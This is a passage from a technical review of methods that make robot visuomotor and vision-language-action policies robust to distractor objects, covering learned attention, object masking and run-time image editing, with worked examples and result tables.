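Success in altered scenes had a correlation of 0.81 with attention mass and −0.87 with entropy. AFA raised attention mass and lowered entropy. These correlations are stronger than most of those found for general segmentation ability, and they concern the robot's own scenes rather than ordinary photographs. But they come from only seven transformers, with and without AFA. If the correlations pool both groups, as the plotted overall trend does, they may partly reflect the difference between the groups.

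A developer who does not already know which objects are relevant cannot find them with either measure. Entropy would be just as low if the 76% fell on the bowl. Attention mass would be low in that case, but only because a person had excluded the bowl from $R$. If $R$ includes the robot arm, attention mass would also be high for a policy that attends only to the arm and replays a memorised movement.

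### Focus Pooling: a query that changes during the task

AFA's query stays the same throughout a task, although the relevant object changes. Chavan and colleagues found that with two other containers shaped like the target container in the scene, picking success barely changed, at 97.5%, but only 33.9% of successful lifts ended in correct placement. AFA can use different heads for the object and the container, but it cannot switch a head from one to the other when the gripper closes.

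Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies*, let the query depend on the robot's state. A learned vector $z_0$ becomes the first query through a scaling and a shift that the gripper's position and opening, $p$, determine:

$$q_0 = (1 + \gamma(p)) \odot z_0 + \beta(p)$$

In each of three rounds, the query attends over the image to produce a summary, which then adjusts the query in the same way for the next round. This helps when the same gripper position occurs at different stages of a task. Focus Pooling also takes features from an early ResNet layer, where small objects have not yet blended into their surroundings, and trains that part of the network together with the policy.

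Besides the imitation loss, the method's only guidance is a weak term that draws attention towards the place where the gripper will next stop, open or close. The demonstrations already contain this information, so nobody has to label anything. The term fades to zero over the first 5,000 training steps.

Focus Pooling averaged a 52.7% success rate on six simulated tasks from MimicGen, with 100 demonstrations each. The best baseline, which predicts a region and zooms in on it, averaged 38.7%, and AFA averaged 36.0%. Without the early guidance, Focus Pooling still averaged 46.2%. On three physical tasks, Focus Pooling succeeded in 80.0% of trials, compared with 56.7% for the best baseline and 50.0% for AFA.

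Wang and colleagues ran all these tests in the kinds of scenes that the policies had trained on, without adding distractors or changing the lighting or textures. Their results show that Focus Pooling learns more from the same demonstrations, but not whether it is more robust.

AFA was designed to use a frozen encoder, but with one it had almost no success on MimicGen, so the comparison used a version whose encoder trained along with the policy. This is a problem for AFA because its robustness results all come from frozen encoders, and a trainable encoder can also learn to pass on information about a nuisance object.

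### Does learned attention settle on the nuisance object?

The main objection to all three methods is that the loss that trains their attention does not distinguish causes from other predictors. Let $s_i$ be the score of patch $i$, $a_i$ its weight, $v_i$ the vector it contributes, and $z = \sum_i a_i v_i$ the summary that the policy receives. The action loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes with the score as

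$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = a_i\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} \cdot (v_i - z)$$

Training raises a patch's score when this quantity is negative, meaning that moving the summary towards that patch would reduce the error in the predicted action. In the coffee demonstrations, the bowl's patches can meet this condition as easily as the cup's. As their scores rise, the bowl's share of the summary grows, and the policy comes to depend on the bowl.

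How far this goes depends on which object is the more precise guide. Suppose the cup and the bowl each give an estimate of where the hand should go, with independent errors of variance $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. If the policy puts weight $a$ on the cup and $1 - a$ on the bowl, its expected squared error in training is $a^2\sigma_c^2 + (1-a)^2\sigma_b^2$, which is lowest at

$$a = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

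If the bowl always stands in the same place relative to the cup and the camera locates both to within 0.5 cm, the weight splits evenly between the cup and the bowl. Moving the bowl by 20 cm then shifts the robot's reach by 10 cm. If a person placed the bowl by hand, with a spread of 2 cm, the cup gets 94% of the weight and the reach shifts by 1.1 cm. But if the bowl stands in its exact place and the gripper hides most of the cup, so that the camera's estimate of the cup's position is off by 2 cm, the bowl gets 94% and the reach shifts by almost 19 cm.

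Despite this objection, learned attention can still go to the right object. When a task requires precision, attention tends to favour the object the robot has to touch, as long as the other objects move around a little. The risk of attending to the wrong object is greatest with fixtures and with targets that are small or often hidden.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a query that starts at random may settle on irrelevant locations. Features at those locations also contain information about the wider scene, so they can predict the action well enough to reinforce the mistake. The early guidance is partly meant to prevent this. It helped most on tasks with little variation in layout, such as threading, where it raised success from 29.3% to 40.7%. A bowl that always accompanies the cup could mislead the query in the same way, but the guidance might counter this because the gripper's next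 stop is at the cup.

As with OREO's masks, the mixing of features also makes the attention maps harder to interpret. In the layer that Focus Pooling normally uses, the feature at one location can depend on a window wider than the whole simulated image, so the policy may still use the bowl even when the attention map is centred on the cup.

No published experiment with AFA or Focus Pooling has put a nuisance object in the demonstrations and then moved or removed it. AFA's physical demonstrations contained no distractors, so the imitation loss could not have rewarded attention to one. VIOLA's tests added distractors only after training. The objection therefore remains untested for these methods, even though AFA scored 75% among new distractors.

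The closest evidence comes from other policies, such as those that learned to attend to the bowl in Dai and colleagues' coffee task. In *CUPID*'s book-pulling task, the base policy succeeded in only 44% of trials, even though some demonstrations broke the link between motion and background. When the background was white, the policy often pulled the book out horizontally despite another book lying on top. It used none of the three attention methods, and the misleading cue was a colour, not an object.

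ACT's failure on Chen and colleagues' cleared table is not another case of causal confusion, because the missing cubes had never varied with the action. The policy also seems to have kept track of its target, since it still touched the red cube in 87% of trials but lifted it in only 54%.

Better attention could come from outside the demonstrations, for example from a person's gaze or a vision-language model. *GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, 2026) lets a user click on the right points when attention drifts in an unfamiliar scene. Different demonstrations could also help. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a second person moves or rotates objects while the operator is still working, and the operator has to adapt. Training on such data raised success in a simulated packing task from 54.7% to 69.7%. In the coffee task, this procedure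 would break the link between the bowl's position and the cup's if the second person thought to move one without the other.

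## Training on images that show only the task's objects

Learned attention may not ignore the bowl, so a developer can remove it from every image before training the policy. This requires a person to specify which objects to keep and a vision system to find them in each frame.

*Augmented Reality for RObots (ARRO)* (Mirjalili, Jülg and colleagues, 2025) uses pretrained vision models to keep only the robot's gripper fingers and the task's objects, and places them on an artificial background. The policy receives these images both in training and in use.

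### How ARRO builds an image

A person first describes the objects in the task, such as a blue cube and a red cross. In the first frame of an episode, the detector Grounding DINO draws a box around each object that matches a description. Detectors often miss robot grippers, which are rare in their training data, so ARRO also uses the segmentation model SAM 2 to divide the frame into regions and prints a number on each one. The vision-language model GPT-4o then picks the numbers that mark the gripper's fingers and any simply shaped objects.

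SAM 2 outlines the chosen items and tracks them through the later frames, so GPT-4o has to run only once per episode. Let $S_t$ be 1 at the pixels of the chosen items and 0 elsewhere, $I_t$ the camera image, and $I_B$ the artificial background. The policy receives

$$\tilde{I}_t = S_t \odot I_t + (1 - S_t) \odot I_B$$

The background is a coloured grid that never changes. The objects keep their original positions in the image, so the policy has the position information that Chapin and colleagues' baseline with SAM and DINOv2 lacked.

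### ARRO's tests

The physical tests covered four tasks, with 90 demonstrations each: picking up a cube, pushing a cube to a cross, placing a toy octopus next to a doll, and dropping a cube into a box and closing the lid. Mirjalili and colleagues trained three versions of Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by starting with random ones and gradually removing noise. One version was trained on raw images, one on the segmented items against a plain black background, and one on ARRO's images with the grid.

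They then changed the background, the table's texture and the robot's appearance, added irrelevant objects, and ran ten trials per task with each version. ARRO did best on all four tasks, while the policy trained on raw images got much worse on every one. They made all the changes at once, so the result does not show how much of the decline the irrelevant objects caused.

A second test did focus on distractors. The robot had to push one of two blue cubes, for example the one farther from a yellow cube. With ARRO it reliably pushed the correct cube, whereas the raw-image policy often chose the wrong one or switched between them. But Diffusion Policy takes only images as input, so the raw-image version had no information about which cube to push. The test therefore shows that masking can convey an instruction to an image-only policy, but it provides little evidence about robustness.

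The simulated tests reveal more about the effect of the background. The policies learned from 900 scripted demonstrations of picking up a cube, then were tested in 100 trials on the same robot arm and 100 on a different one. Mirjalili and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenVLA and Octo, another large pretrained policy, on the same task.

| Policy | Robot arm | Raw images | Black background | Grid background |
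|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | Same | 95% | 15% | 100% |
| Diffusion Policy | New | 0% | 12% | 99% |
| Octo | Same | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Octo | New | 12% | 7% | 14% |
| OpenVLA | Same | 14% | 50% | 51% |
| OpenVLA | New | 4% | 36% | 41% |

With the grid, Diffusion Policy worked almost perfectly on an arm it had never seen, because the mask hides all of the arm except the fingers. The 15% result is more surprising because that policy failed in the same scene it had trained on, so the deleted background must have contained something useful. Mirjalili and colleagues suggest that masking can discard helpful visual cues, and the grid apparently replaces them with fixed reference points. However, OpenVLA hardly needed the grid, so the effect depends on the policy.

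### Objects as clouds of points

An earlier design, GROOT, goes beyond masking and gives the policy the objects in three dimensions. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Generalizable Manipulation Policies with Object-Centric 3D Representations*, had a demonstrator mark the relevant objects on a single frame with a few mouse clicks. A tracker carries the outlines through all the demonstrations. A depth camera measures how far away each outlined pixel is, which gives its position in space. For a pixel $(u, v)$ at depth $d$, the standard formula is

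$$P = R\left(d\,K^{-1}(u, v, 1)^\top\right) + t$$

where $K$ describes the camera's lens, and $R$ and $t$ convert the result into coordinates measured from the robot's base. If someone moves the camera and enters its new position, the cup's points stay where they were, apart from surfaces that come into view or disappear.

GROOT comes from the group that built VIOLA, and comparing them isolates fairly well the value of telling a policy which objects matter. Both used the same type of transformer and the same depth information, but VIOLA had to learn which of its boxes were relevant. On three simulated household tasks in familiar scenes, VIOLA averaged 79% and GROOT 73%. Under different lighting and with a tablecloth that had objects printed on it, VIOLA fell to 18% and GROOT only to 68%. A detector that looks for anything resembling an object may well put boxes around the printed ones.

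GROOT also hides random groups of points during training, whereas VIOLA does not hide any of its boxes. This difference probably does not explain the gap between them, because a third policy that hid random image patches without separating objects fell from 74% to 30%. On a physical arm, Zhu and colleagues ran 30 trials per task with various table colours, lighting conditions and distracting objects. GROOT still had high success rates, and most of its failures were grasps that missed by a few millimetres.

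### Objects in flat colours

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) remove even more from the image in *Foundation and Small Models Coordination for Visuomotor Policy Learning*. Their method, semantic repainting, fills the robot's outline with one fixed colour and the target's with another, on a black background, so the policy receives only shapes and positions. SAM3, a newer segmentation model, finds both outlines from text prompts. The policy again trains on the same kind of image it receives in use.

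The table gives success rates for a policy trained on raw images and one trained on repainted images, first in familiar scenes and then in altered ones.

| Task | What changed | Raw images | Repainted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a cube | Cube colour | 98.7% → 62.9% | 98.7% → 89.5% |
| Lifting a cube | Table colour | 98.7% → 18.4% | 98.7% → 90.7% |
| Grasping a Lego piece | New distractors and layout | 98.0% → 15.0% | 96.0% → 93.3% |
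| Closing a microwave | Table colour | 80.7% → 9.8% | 86.7% → 83.6% |
| Touching a marker (physical arm) | Table surface | 61.7% → about 23% | 88.3% → about 83% |

The Lego task is the clearest test of new distractors because its demonstrations came from an uncluttered scene. Adding clutter lowered the raw-image policy's performance by 83 points but the repainted-image policy's by less than 3.

Ding and colleagues also compared repainting with a mask that keeps the original colours, as ARRO does. When they changed the colours of objects, the success rate for lifting a cube was 89.5% with repainting and 75.5% with the mask. For closing a microwave, the rates were 85.3% and 12.7%. The comparison largely does not test ARRO itself, because the mask used a black background instead of ARRO's grid and the colour changes affected the task's own objects, which ARRO is not designed to hide.

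Filling the target's outline with a single colour can hide which way the object faces. A cup with its handle pointing towards the camera, for example, may have almost the same outline as one with its handle pointing away. A second version of the method fills the outline with estimated depth instead. This raised success at closing the microwave from 86.7% to 96.7% in familiar scenes, but made little difference to lifting the cube.

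### How much of the robot does the policy need to see?

Semantic repainting also removes the robot's own appearance. Lepert, Doshi and Bohg (2025) tested whether this does any harm in *SHADOW*, a paper on transferring a policy from one robot arm to another. Before attempting the transfer, they replaced the arm with a black silhouette in both training and use. In simulation, success at making coffee was 95% with the normal image and 93% with the silhouette. On a physical arm, success at stacking blocks was 70% with the normal image and 76% with the silhouette. None of the differences across ten tasks was statistically significant, but the physical tests had only 25 trials per condition and could have missed a moderate loss.

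The silhouette still shows where the hand is. When Ding and colleagues removed the robot from the image and left only the target, success at lifting a cube fell from 98.7% to 7.3%. Their policy appears to use only images, so it no longer had any information about its hand. GROOT leaves the robot out of its point clouds without a similar drop, probably because its policy also receives readings from the robot's sensors. The arm's colour and texture therefore seem unnecessary in these tasks, but the policy still needs the arm's position, whether from images or sensors.

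A policy can also learn to depend on the silhouette itself. In another test by Lepert and colleagues, a policy trained with its arm blacked out succeeded in 94% of trials on that arm but in only 2% and 0% on two arms with other shapes. Their full method solves this by drawing the silhouettes of both arms on every image.

### What happens to the bowl

Suppose that the list of objects for the coffee task contains the cup but not the bowl. ARRO then covers the bowl with the grid in every demonstration. Write $\tilde{I}(c, b)$ for the masked image with the cup at position $c$ and the bowl at position $b$. As long as the mask is correct and the bowl does not hide part of the cup, the image is the same wherever the bowl stands, so

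$$\pi(\tilde{I}(c, b)) = \pi(\tilde{I}(c, b'))$$

for any two positions $b$ and $b'$. This holds for any policy, however it was trained, because its input does not change. The policy also cannot fit the demonstrations by moving to the spot right of the bowl, so it has to learn a rule that uses the cup. In the linear example used earlier for dropout, this is the policy that sees only the cup, which had by far the lowest test error.

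The best argument for masking is that it prevents the policy from learning to rely on the bowl, even if every cup in the demonstrations appears with one. ARRO deletes the bowl's pixels before they reach any network that learns from the expert's actions. None of the methods discussed so far can match this, because OREO hides the bowl only some of the time and learned attention can return to it.

The masked image can still contain a little information about a hidden distractor. If a bowl always covers the left edge of the cup in the training images, the cup's outline has a notch that disappears when someone moves the bowl.

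The argument also depends on the list containing only objects the task needs. If the person who writes it includes the bowl, perhaps because it looks like part of the coffee set, the policy can rely on the bowl as much as before, even with perfect masks. GPT-4o does not remove this dependence in ARRO, because it matches a person's words to regions of the image and does not decide what the task needs.

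So far, the benefit has only been inferred. The tests of ARRO, GROOT and semantic repainting changed the scene after training, but none moved an object that had predicted the expert's actions in the demonstrations.

### When the mask is wrong

If SAM 2 loses track of the cup, the grid replaces it in the policy's input and the table appears empty, even though the cup is in plain view of the camera. ARRO can recover from short interruptions. When the toy octopus and the gripper briefly hid the doll, the doll's outline came back once the view was clear. But ARRO looks for objects only in the first frame, so it cannot find one that starts inside a closed drawer.

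Choosing the wrong object is harder to notice. If the system keeps the red kettle instead of the cup, the policy receives a clean image of a single object and may reach for the kettle competently. Similar objects make this more likely. GROOT recognises new objects by comparing their features with those of the originals, so if two mugs are on the table, it treats both as candidates. *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys* (2025), whose policy reads image features only from inside the target's mask, reports that a second copy of the target was an especially difficult distractor. *MaskHarness-WAM* (2026) checks the mask before each stage of a task and segments the scene again if the check fails.

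A mask can also be in the wrong place. Lepert and colleagues compute the robot's silhouette from its joint angles and the camera's position. When they added random errors of about 1 cm and 5 degrees to the camera's position, success at placing a mug in a container fell from 98% to 64%, and success with a hexagonal object fell from 76% to 16%. With errors twice as large, the rates were 20% and 0%.

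Pretrained segmenters are not always accurate enough to use as they are. On one simulated task, Ding and colleagues found that SAM3 missed the robot completely and that its masks of the target had a Jaccard index of only 0.14 to 0.33. After brief fine-tuning on correct masks from the training scene, the index was about 0.99 for both the robot and the target, even with new table colours. On the physical arm, a person fixed wrong training masks by clicking on the correct object.

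Other results suggest more tolerance. Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, present MaskLAM, which learns from videos that contain no record of the robot's actions. One network compares two frames and summarises the change between them as a latent action, a stand-in for the missing action. A second network uses the earlier frame and this summary to predict the later frame. If the background is moving, the summary fills up with background motion. MaskLAM therefore counts prediction errors only at the robot's pixels, marked by the mask $M_{t+1}$:

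$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\lVert M_{t+1} \rVert_1} \left\lVert M_{t+1} \odot (\hat{o}_{t+1} - o_{t+1}) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the real later frame and $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ the predicted one. Fechner and colleagues shrank or enlarged the masks by up to three pixels, which lowered the Jaccard index to between 0.4 and 0.6. MaskLAM's latent actions still predicted the robot's true actions more accurately than those of three other methods did.

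This result does not show that ARRO could use masks that poor, because MaskLAM's networks still receive the whole image. A bad mask misdirects some of the training but hides nothing. The mask errors were also of a mild kind. If a cup appears as a square 12 pixels wide, trimming two pixels from every side of its mask gives a Jaccard index of 0.44 and leaves the mask's centre in place. Sliding the mask five pixels sideways gives a similar index, 0.41, but in a repainted image the policy would see the cup almost half its width from its real position.

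The grasping study provides more direct evidence because its masks control what the policy sees. Disturbing the box that guided the segmenter lowered success only slightly. The policy works with whole image patches, so a small error usually leaves the selection of patches unchanged. *LiLo-VLA* (2026) prepares its policy for bad masks by simulating the visual flaws that masking causes during training.

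### Objects that matter although nobody listed them

MaskLAM applies its mask to the loss instead of the image because, Fechner and colleagues argue, the robot is easy to identify but listing in advance everything it will interact with is impractical. The same argument applies to ARRO. When they masked the image instead, their results were just as good, which they attribute to test tasks in which the robot's movement depended on little outside its own body.

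In kitchen manipulation, however, the mask can hide an object that influences the expert's actions. Suppose that in half of the coffee demonstrations the kettle blocks the direct path to the cup, and the expert swings 10 cm to one side to avoid it. The kettle is not on the list of task objects, so the mask deletes it, and identical images now come with two different movements. A policy that predicts the average movement swings 5 cm to the side every time, which may not be enough. Diffusion Policy can learn both movements, but it has to choose between them without seeing the kettle, so when the kettle is in the way, it would still take the direct path about half of the time. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, because the mask would delete the kettle from those too.

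Masking out the surfaces that objects rest on causes a different problem. With a single camera, a cup that appears higher in the image may be farther away, or it may be standing on a book. The book and the table's edge would help show which, but the mask removes them, and ARRO's grid stays the same wherever the table is. GROOT's depth camera would measure the cup's height directly, although GROOT would still leave out the kettle. Containers are also easy to omit from the masked image, because an instruction such as "put the cube away" does not mention the drawer.

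One response is to black out only the objects that the robot should ignore. *HSC-VLA* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to mark these objects for a two-armed robot working at a crowded supermarket shelf. Any object the model overlooks stays visible, so this kind of mistake may leave a distractor in the image but does not hide an obstacle. As with ARRO, the policy sees masked images both in training and in use.

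### When relevance changes during a task

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of not updating the mask during the task by comparing raw images, a mask computed once at the start, and a mask updated throughout.

| Task | No mask | Fixed mask | Updated mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a bottle upright in dense clutter (100 trials) | 56% | 69% | 80% |
| Collecting several bowls in one place (50 trials) | 40% | 10% | 72% |

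On the longer task, the fixed mask was much worse than no mask. Liu and colleagues explain that it goes out of date as objects move and may cover regions that have since become relevant. A tracker like ARRO's would fix only the first problem, by keeping the mask on the moving objects. It would not add an object that becomes relevant partway through the task. Mirjalili and colleagues suggest querying the vision-language model again after important actions.

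Keeping every object that any stage needs would avoid such omissions, but it can bring back nuisance objects. If the coffee capsule always lies next to the cup, its position predicts the first grasp as well as the bowl's did, but the capsule has to stay on the list because the robot needs it later. *LiLo-VLA* notes that policies often overfit to objects that matter only for other skills.

Other systems therefore choose the objects again at each stage. *ACE* (2026) gives its policy a grey-scale mask, with one shade for the object to pick up and another for the place to put it. The same shade can mark a different object in the next step, so the policy does not have to learn anything new. *ST-VLA* (2026) uses a reference path for the current stage, keeping the objects that the path crosses and painting over the others. This rule could keep a kettle that stands in the way, if the segmenter has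 detected it.

Both systems must also detect when each stage ends. If they switch to the next one too early, the cup disappears from the image while the gripper is still closing on it.

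## Editing distractors out at run time

ARRO depends on a policy trained on masked images. A VLA trained on ordinary camera images has had no training on ARRO's grid, and retraining a model with billions of parameters is expensive. The alternative is to edit each image before it reaches the policy so that it looks more like a training image. Most of these methods use inpainting, in which a vision model replaces an object with a plausible continuation of its surroundings, such as filling in the counter where the red kettle stood.

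### BYOVLA: perturb a region, then decide

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, presented an early method called BYOVLA, short for "Bring Your Own VLA". At the start of a task, GPT-4o receives the image and the instruction and lists the objects and background areas that the task does not need. A segmentation model outlines them. BYOVLA then blurs each listed object, or adds noise to each listed background area, and measures how much the policy's actions change:

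$$\Delta(o, r) = \frac{1}{K T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \sqrt{\langle w\, \Delta a_t^k,\ \Delta a_t^k \rangle}$$

Here $\Delta a_t^k$ is the difference between the policy's actions for the original image $o$ and for the same image with region $r$ perturbed. The average is over $K$ sampled action sequences and the $T$ steps that the policy plans ahead. The weights $w$ include only the change in the robot hand's position, so the result is a distance. BYOVLA inpaints an object only if this distance reaches 2 mm, and recolours a background area only if it reaches 1 mm.

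Suppose the policy would move the hand 10 mm forward. If blurring the kettle makes the policy also move the hand 3 mm to the left, BYOVLA paints over the kettle. It leaves a knife in the image if blurring the knife shifts the action by only half a millimetre.

Hancock and colleagues tested BYOVLA on Octo, which had to put a carrot on a plate in a toy kitchen and succeeded in 67% of trials without distractors. Adding five irrelevant objects lowered its success rate by 40%, and BYOVLA restored it. A version without the perturbation test, which painted over everything on GPT-4o's list, did not restore it. In one trial, BYOVLA removed a towel, an orange and a doughnut, and the robot succeeded. The version without the test also removed a knife and a cup, and the robot failed. Octo's training images often contained such objects, so removing them all may have made the kitchen less like the scenes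 in its training data.

OpenVLA always put an aubergine in a pot when the scene was clear, but its success rate fell by 40% with seven distractors. By contrast with the earlier result, BYOVLA and the version without the test both recovered 20 to 25 points, so the evidence for selective editing comes from one policy doing one task. GPT-4o often missed the silver lids on the stove, which probably helps explain why neither version recovered the rest.

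### Sensitivity and meaning as tests of a distractor

GPT-4o classifies an object by its meaning, so its answer should be the same whichever policy controls the robot, but the perturbation test measures a property of one particular policy. *Distracted Robot* shows that one policy often succeeds in clutter where another fails. Two VLAs, π0 and CogACT, succeeded in nearly the same share of cluttered scenes (47% and 48%), but π0 succeeded in only about 45% of the scenes where CogACT did.

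Sensitivity alone cannot identify distractors, because blurring an object the task needs, such as the cup, should also change the action. BYOVLA therefore edits an object only if the policy is sensitive to it and GPT-4o lists it as irrelevant to the task. Even an object that meets both conditions may not be harming the policy. If the kettle is in the way and the policy correctly steers around it, blurring the kettle also changes the action. GPT-4o may still list the kettle as irrelevant to making coffee, and BYOVLA would then erase an obstacle that the policy had been avoiding.

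The test can also miss a real distractor. A blurred red kettle is still a red shape in the same place, so a policy that responds to colour and position may barely react to the blur. Hancock and colleagues found blurring too weak for backgrounds, so they used noise there.

### "Put spoon on towel"

In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) dropped the sensitivity test and relied on meaning alone. For the instruction "put spoon on towel", their system extracts the target (spoon) and the destination (towel), then adds the robot to form the protected set. A separate list of possible clutter, such as spatula, fork and knife, forms the removal set. SAM3 searches the first image for every item in both sets.

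SAM3 processes each word separately, so it may label a spatula as a spoon. The system therefore compares its confidence in the two labels. If SAM3 gives the spatula a confidence of 0.6 as a spoon and 0.9 as a spatula, the difference is $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$. The system adds 1 to this difference and multiplies by the spoon confidence to get a score of $(1 - 0.3) \times 0.6 = 0.42$. A real spoon with a confidence of 0.8 and no competing label would score $(1 + 0.8) \times 0.8 = 1.44$. Only the highest-scoring candidate keeps its protection.

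The area to inpaint is then

$$M_{\mathrm{inp}} = \mathrm{dilate}(M_{\mathrm{dist}}, r_d) \setminus \mathrm{dilate}(M_{\mathrm{safe}}, r_s), \qquad r_s \geq r_d$$

where $M_{\mathrm{dist}}$ marks the clutter, $M_{\mathrm{safe}}$ marks the protected objects, and dilating a mask widens it by the given number of pixels. The backslash removes the protected area from the clutter area. Protection therefore wins wherever the two overlap, at the cost of some leftover clutter. With a protective margin of 8 pixels and a fork 3 pixels from the spoon, a strip of fork 5 pixels wide stays in the image.

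The system inpaints only the first frame and blends the result into all later frames, drawing the robot on top. This takes about five seconds at the start and adds a tenth of a second per step. Because the inpainting isn't repeated, the stored background becomes wrong as soon as a distractor moves.

In simulation, with 18 objects resembling the spoon on the table, π0's success rate rose from 43.0% to 77.5%. Each figure below comes from 200 episodes.

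| Version | Success with 18 similar distractors |
|---|---|
| π0 on unedited images | 43.0% |
| Full system | 77.5% |
| Flat average colour in place of inpainting | 56.5% |
| No check for mislabelled targets | 65.0% |
| No protection for the robot's pixels | 73.0% |

On a second task, putting a carrot on a plate, the policies did consistently worse with the edited images than with the unedited ones. Moderate clutter even helped them slightly. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra objects made the scene look more like the policies' training data or served as visual reference points. This agrees with what happened to Octo in the emptied kitchen, and it means that developers cannot assume that removing objects from an image will improve a policy's performance.

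The clutter list cannot come from the instruction, which does not mention forks or spatulas. Song and colleagues do not say who compiles it, so presumably a developer has to write it in advance. The researchers chose the distractors for their own tests, so they knew what a complete list would contain, but in an unfamiliar kitchen, an unlisted kettle would stay in the image.

*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) avoids this list by asking GPT-4o which objects are relevant and inpainting the rest. In simulated tasks that involve moving one particular bowl, adding extra bowls cut π0.5's success rate from 85% to 50%, and editing brought it back to 69%. The simulator supplied perfect object outlines, so the remaining gap is not due to poor segmentation. On a physical robot, which had to find the outlines itself, π0.5 put the requested toy fruit in a bowl in 18 of 40 trials with editing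 and 2 of 40 without.

### TAG: comparing two predictions

A policy can also repeat a reach it learned in training without responding to the object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a model that still grasped at the usual place after the researchers removed the object. If a policy makes the same movement whether or not the target is visible, the target did not cause that movement. Contrastive methods use this fact to strengthen the part of the prediction that depends on the target.

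Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, compare the probability of each action $a$ given the full image $o$ with its probability given $\hat{o}$, the same image with the target erased:

$$\pi^*(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o) \left( \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid \hat{o})} \right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the policy assigns a 40% probability to reaching for the cup and 60% to reaching for its usual place. Erasing the cup changes these to 10% and 90%. For $\alpha = 1$, the new weights are $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ and $0.6 \times 0.67 = 0.4$, which normalize to an 80% probability of reaching for the cup.

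The method needs no training, but a person or an object detector has to mark the target in the first frame. When a detector marked it, the average success rate on nine simulated tasks rose from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for Octo, and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0.

Zhou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, apply a similar contrast to policies that build an action by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Let $v(x, I)$ be the refinement that the policy proposes for a half-finished action $x$ when it sees image $I$, and let $I_0$ be an image without the target. Target-Agnostic Guidance (TAG) uses

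$$v_{\mathrm{TAG}} = v(x, I_0) + w \left( v(x, I) - v(x, I_0) \right)$$

With $w = 1$, this is the policy's ordinary prediction. A larger $w$ exaggerates whatever the full image adds.

Unlike its predecessor, TAG requires a change to training. In 10% of training examples, Zhou and colleagues inpaint the target out of the main camera's image but keep the expert's action as the label. A vision-language model identifies the target from the instruction and some video frames. At run time, $I_0$ is either a picture of the background without the robot or movable objects, or a black image. The wrist camera's view stays unchanged.

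| Benchmark | π0.5 | TAG with empty background | TAG with black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 95.2% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| LIBERO-Plus (altered scenes) | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.2% |
| VLABench (choosing among similar items) | 29.4% | 55.4% | 48.6% |

The large gain on VLABench is the result most relevant to distractors. On LIBERO-Plus, most of the improvement came from conditions such as a moved camera or image noise. For changed object layouts, the category closest to added clutter, success was 85.5% at baseline, 85.0% with the empty background and 87.0% with the black image.

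The contrast may not produce most of these gains. On LIBERO, the retrained policy already succeeded in 97.05% of trials with $w = 1$, when the contrast has no effect. Training on erased images thus accounts for roughly 1.9 of the 2.7 points gained. Strong guidance lowered success to 91.0% at $w = 3$ and 51.7% at $w = 15$. Zhou and colleagues do not report the separate effects of training and the contrast for VLABench, where the contrast could matter more.

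The explanation that TAG cancels the influence of distractors also has a problem. In a simplified example, the policy's sideways movement is the sum of 6 units due to the cup, 2 due to the kettle and 1 due to habit. If $I_0$ lacks only the cup, it yields 3 units. With $w = 1.5$, the guided movement is $3 + 1.5 \times 6 = 12$, of which the cup contributes 9, the kettle 2 and habit 1, so the cup's influence grows relative to the kettle's. But the empty background lacks the kettle too, so it yields 1 unit, and the guided movement is $1 + 1.5 \times 8 = 13$. The cup now contributes 9 and the kettle 3, the same ratio as without guidance.

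Real policies do not simply add up contributions like this. The version of $I_0$ that should cancel distractors lacks only the target. But when Zhou and colleagues erased the target from each frame as the robot moved, success on LIBERO fell to 64.5%, and to about 13% on its long tasks. They attribute the drop to small inpainting errors that vary from frame to frame and accumulate.

### StageCraft: moving the objects themselves

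Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *StageCraft*, leave the image alone and have the robot clear away harmful objects before it starts the task. To find out which objects are harmful, they run the policy in ten episodes with various distractors and record whether each one succeeds. A vision-language model receives these records and follows a fixed procedure:

1. Group the episodes by which objects were present, and compute the success rate for each group.
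2. Keep the sets of objects with the highest success rate.
3. In a new scene, find the largest of these sets whose objects are all present, and remove every other distractor.

Suppose the policy succeeded in four of five episodes with a sponge on the counter, but in only one of five with a sponge and a kettle. If the new scene has a sponge, a kettle and a book, the robot leaves the sponge and removes the kettle and the book. It removes the book because no successful episode included it.

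This tests sensitivity, as BYOVLA does, but it measures success instead of a change in the action, so an object can stay if it alters the movement without reducing success. Pangaonkar and colleagues tested it with π0.5 and SmolVLA, a smaller model, on three physical tasks with one to five distractors. Success rose by an average of 40 points. The reasoning and tidying added about 200 seconds to each run.

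In simulation, StageCraft took fewer removal steps for the policy trained on more demonstrations. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations always failed with three distractors present, and StageCraft raised its success rate to 66% with an average of 3.1 removal steps. For a policy trained on 250 demonstrations, StageCraft raised the success rate from 85% to 98% with an average of 1.1 steps.

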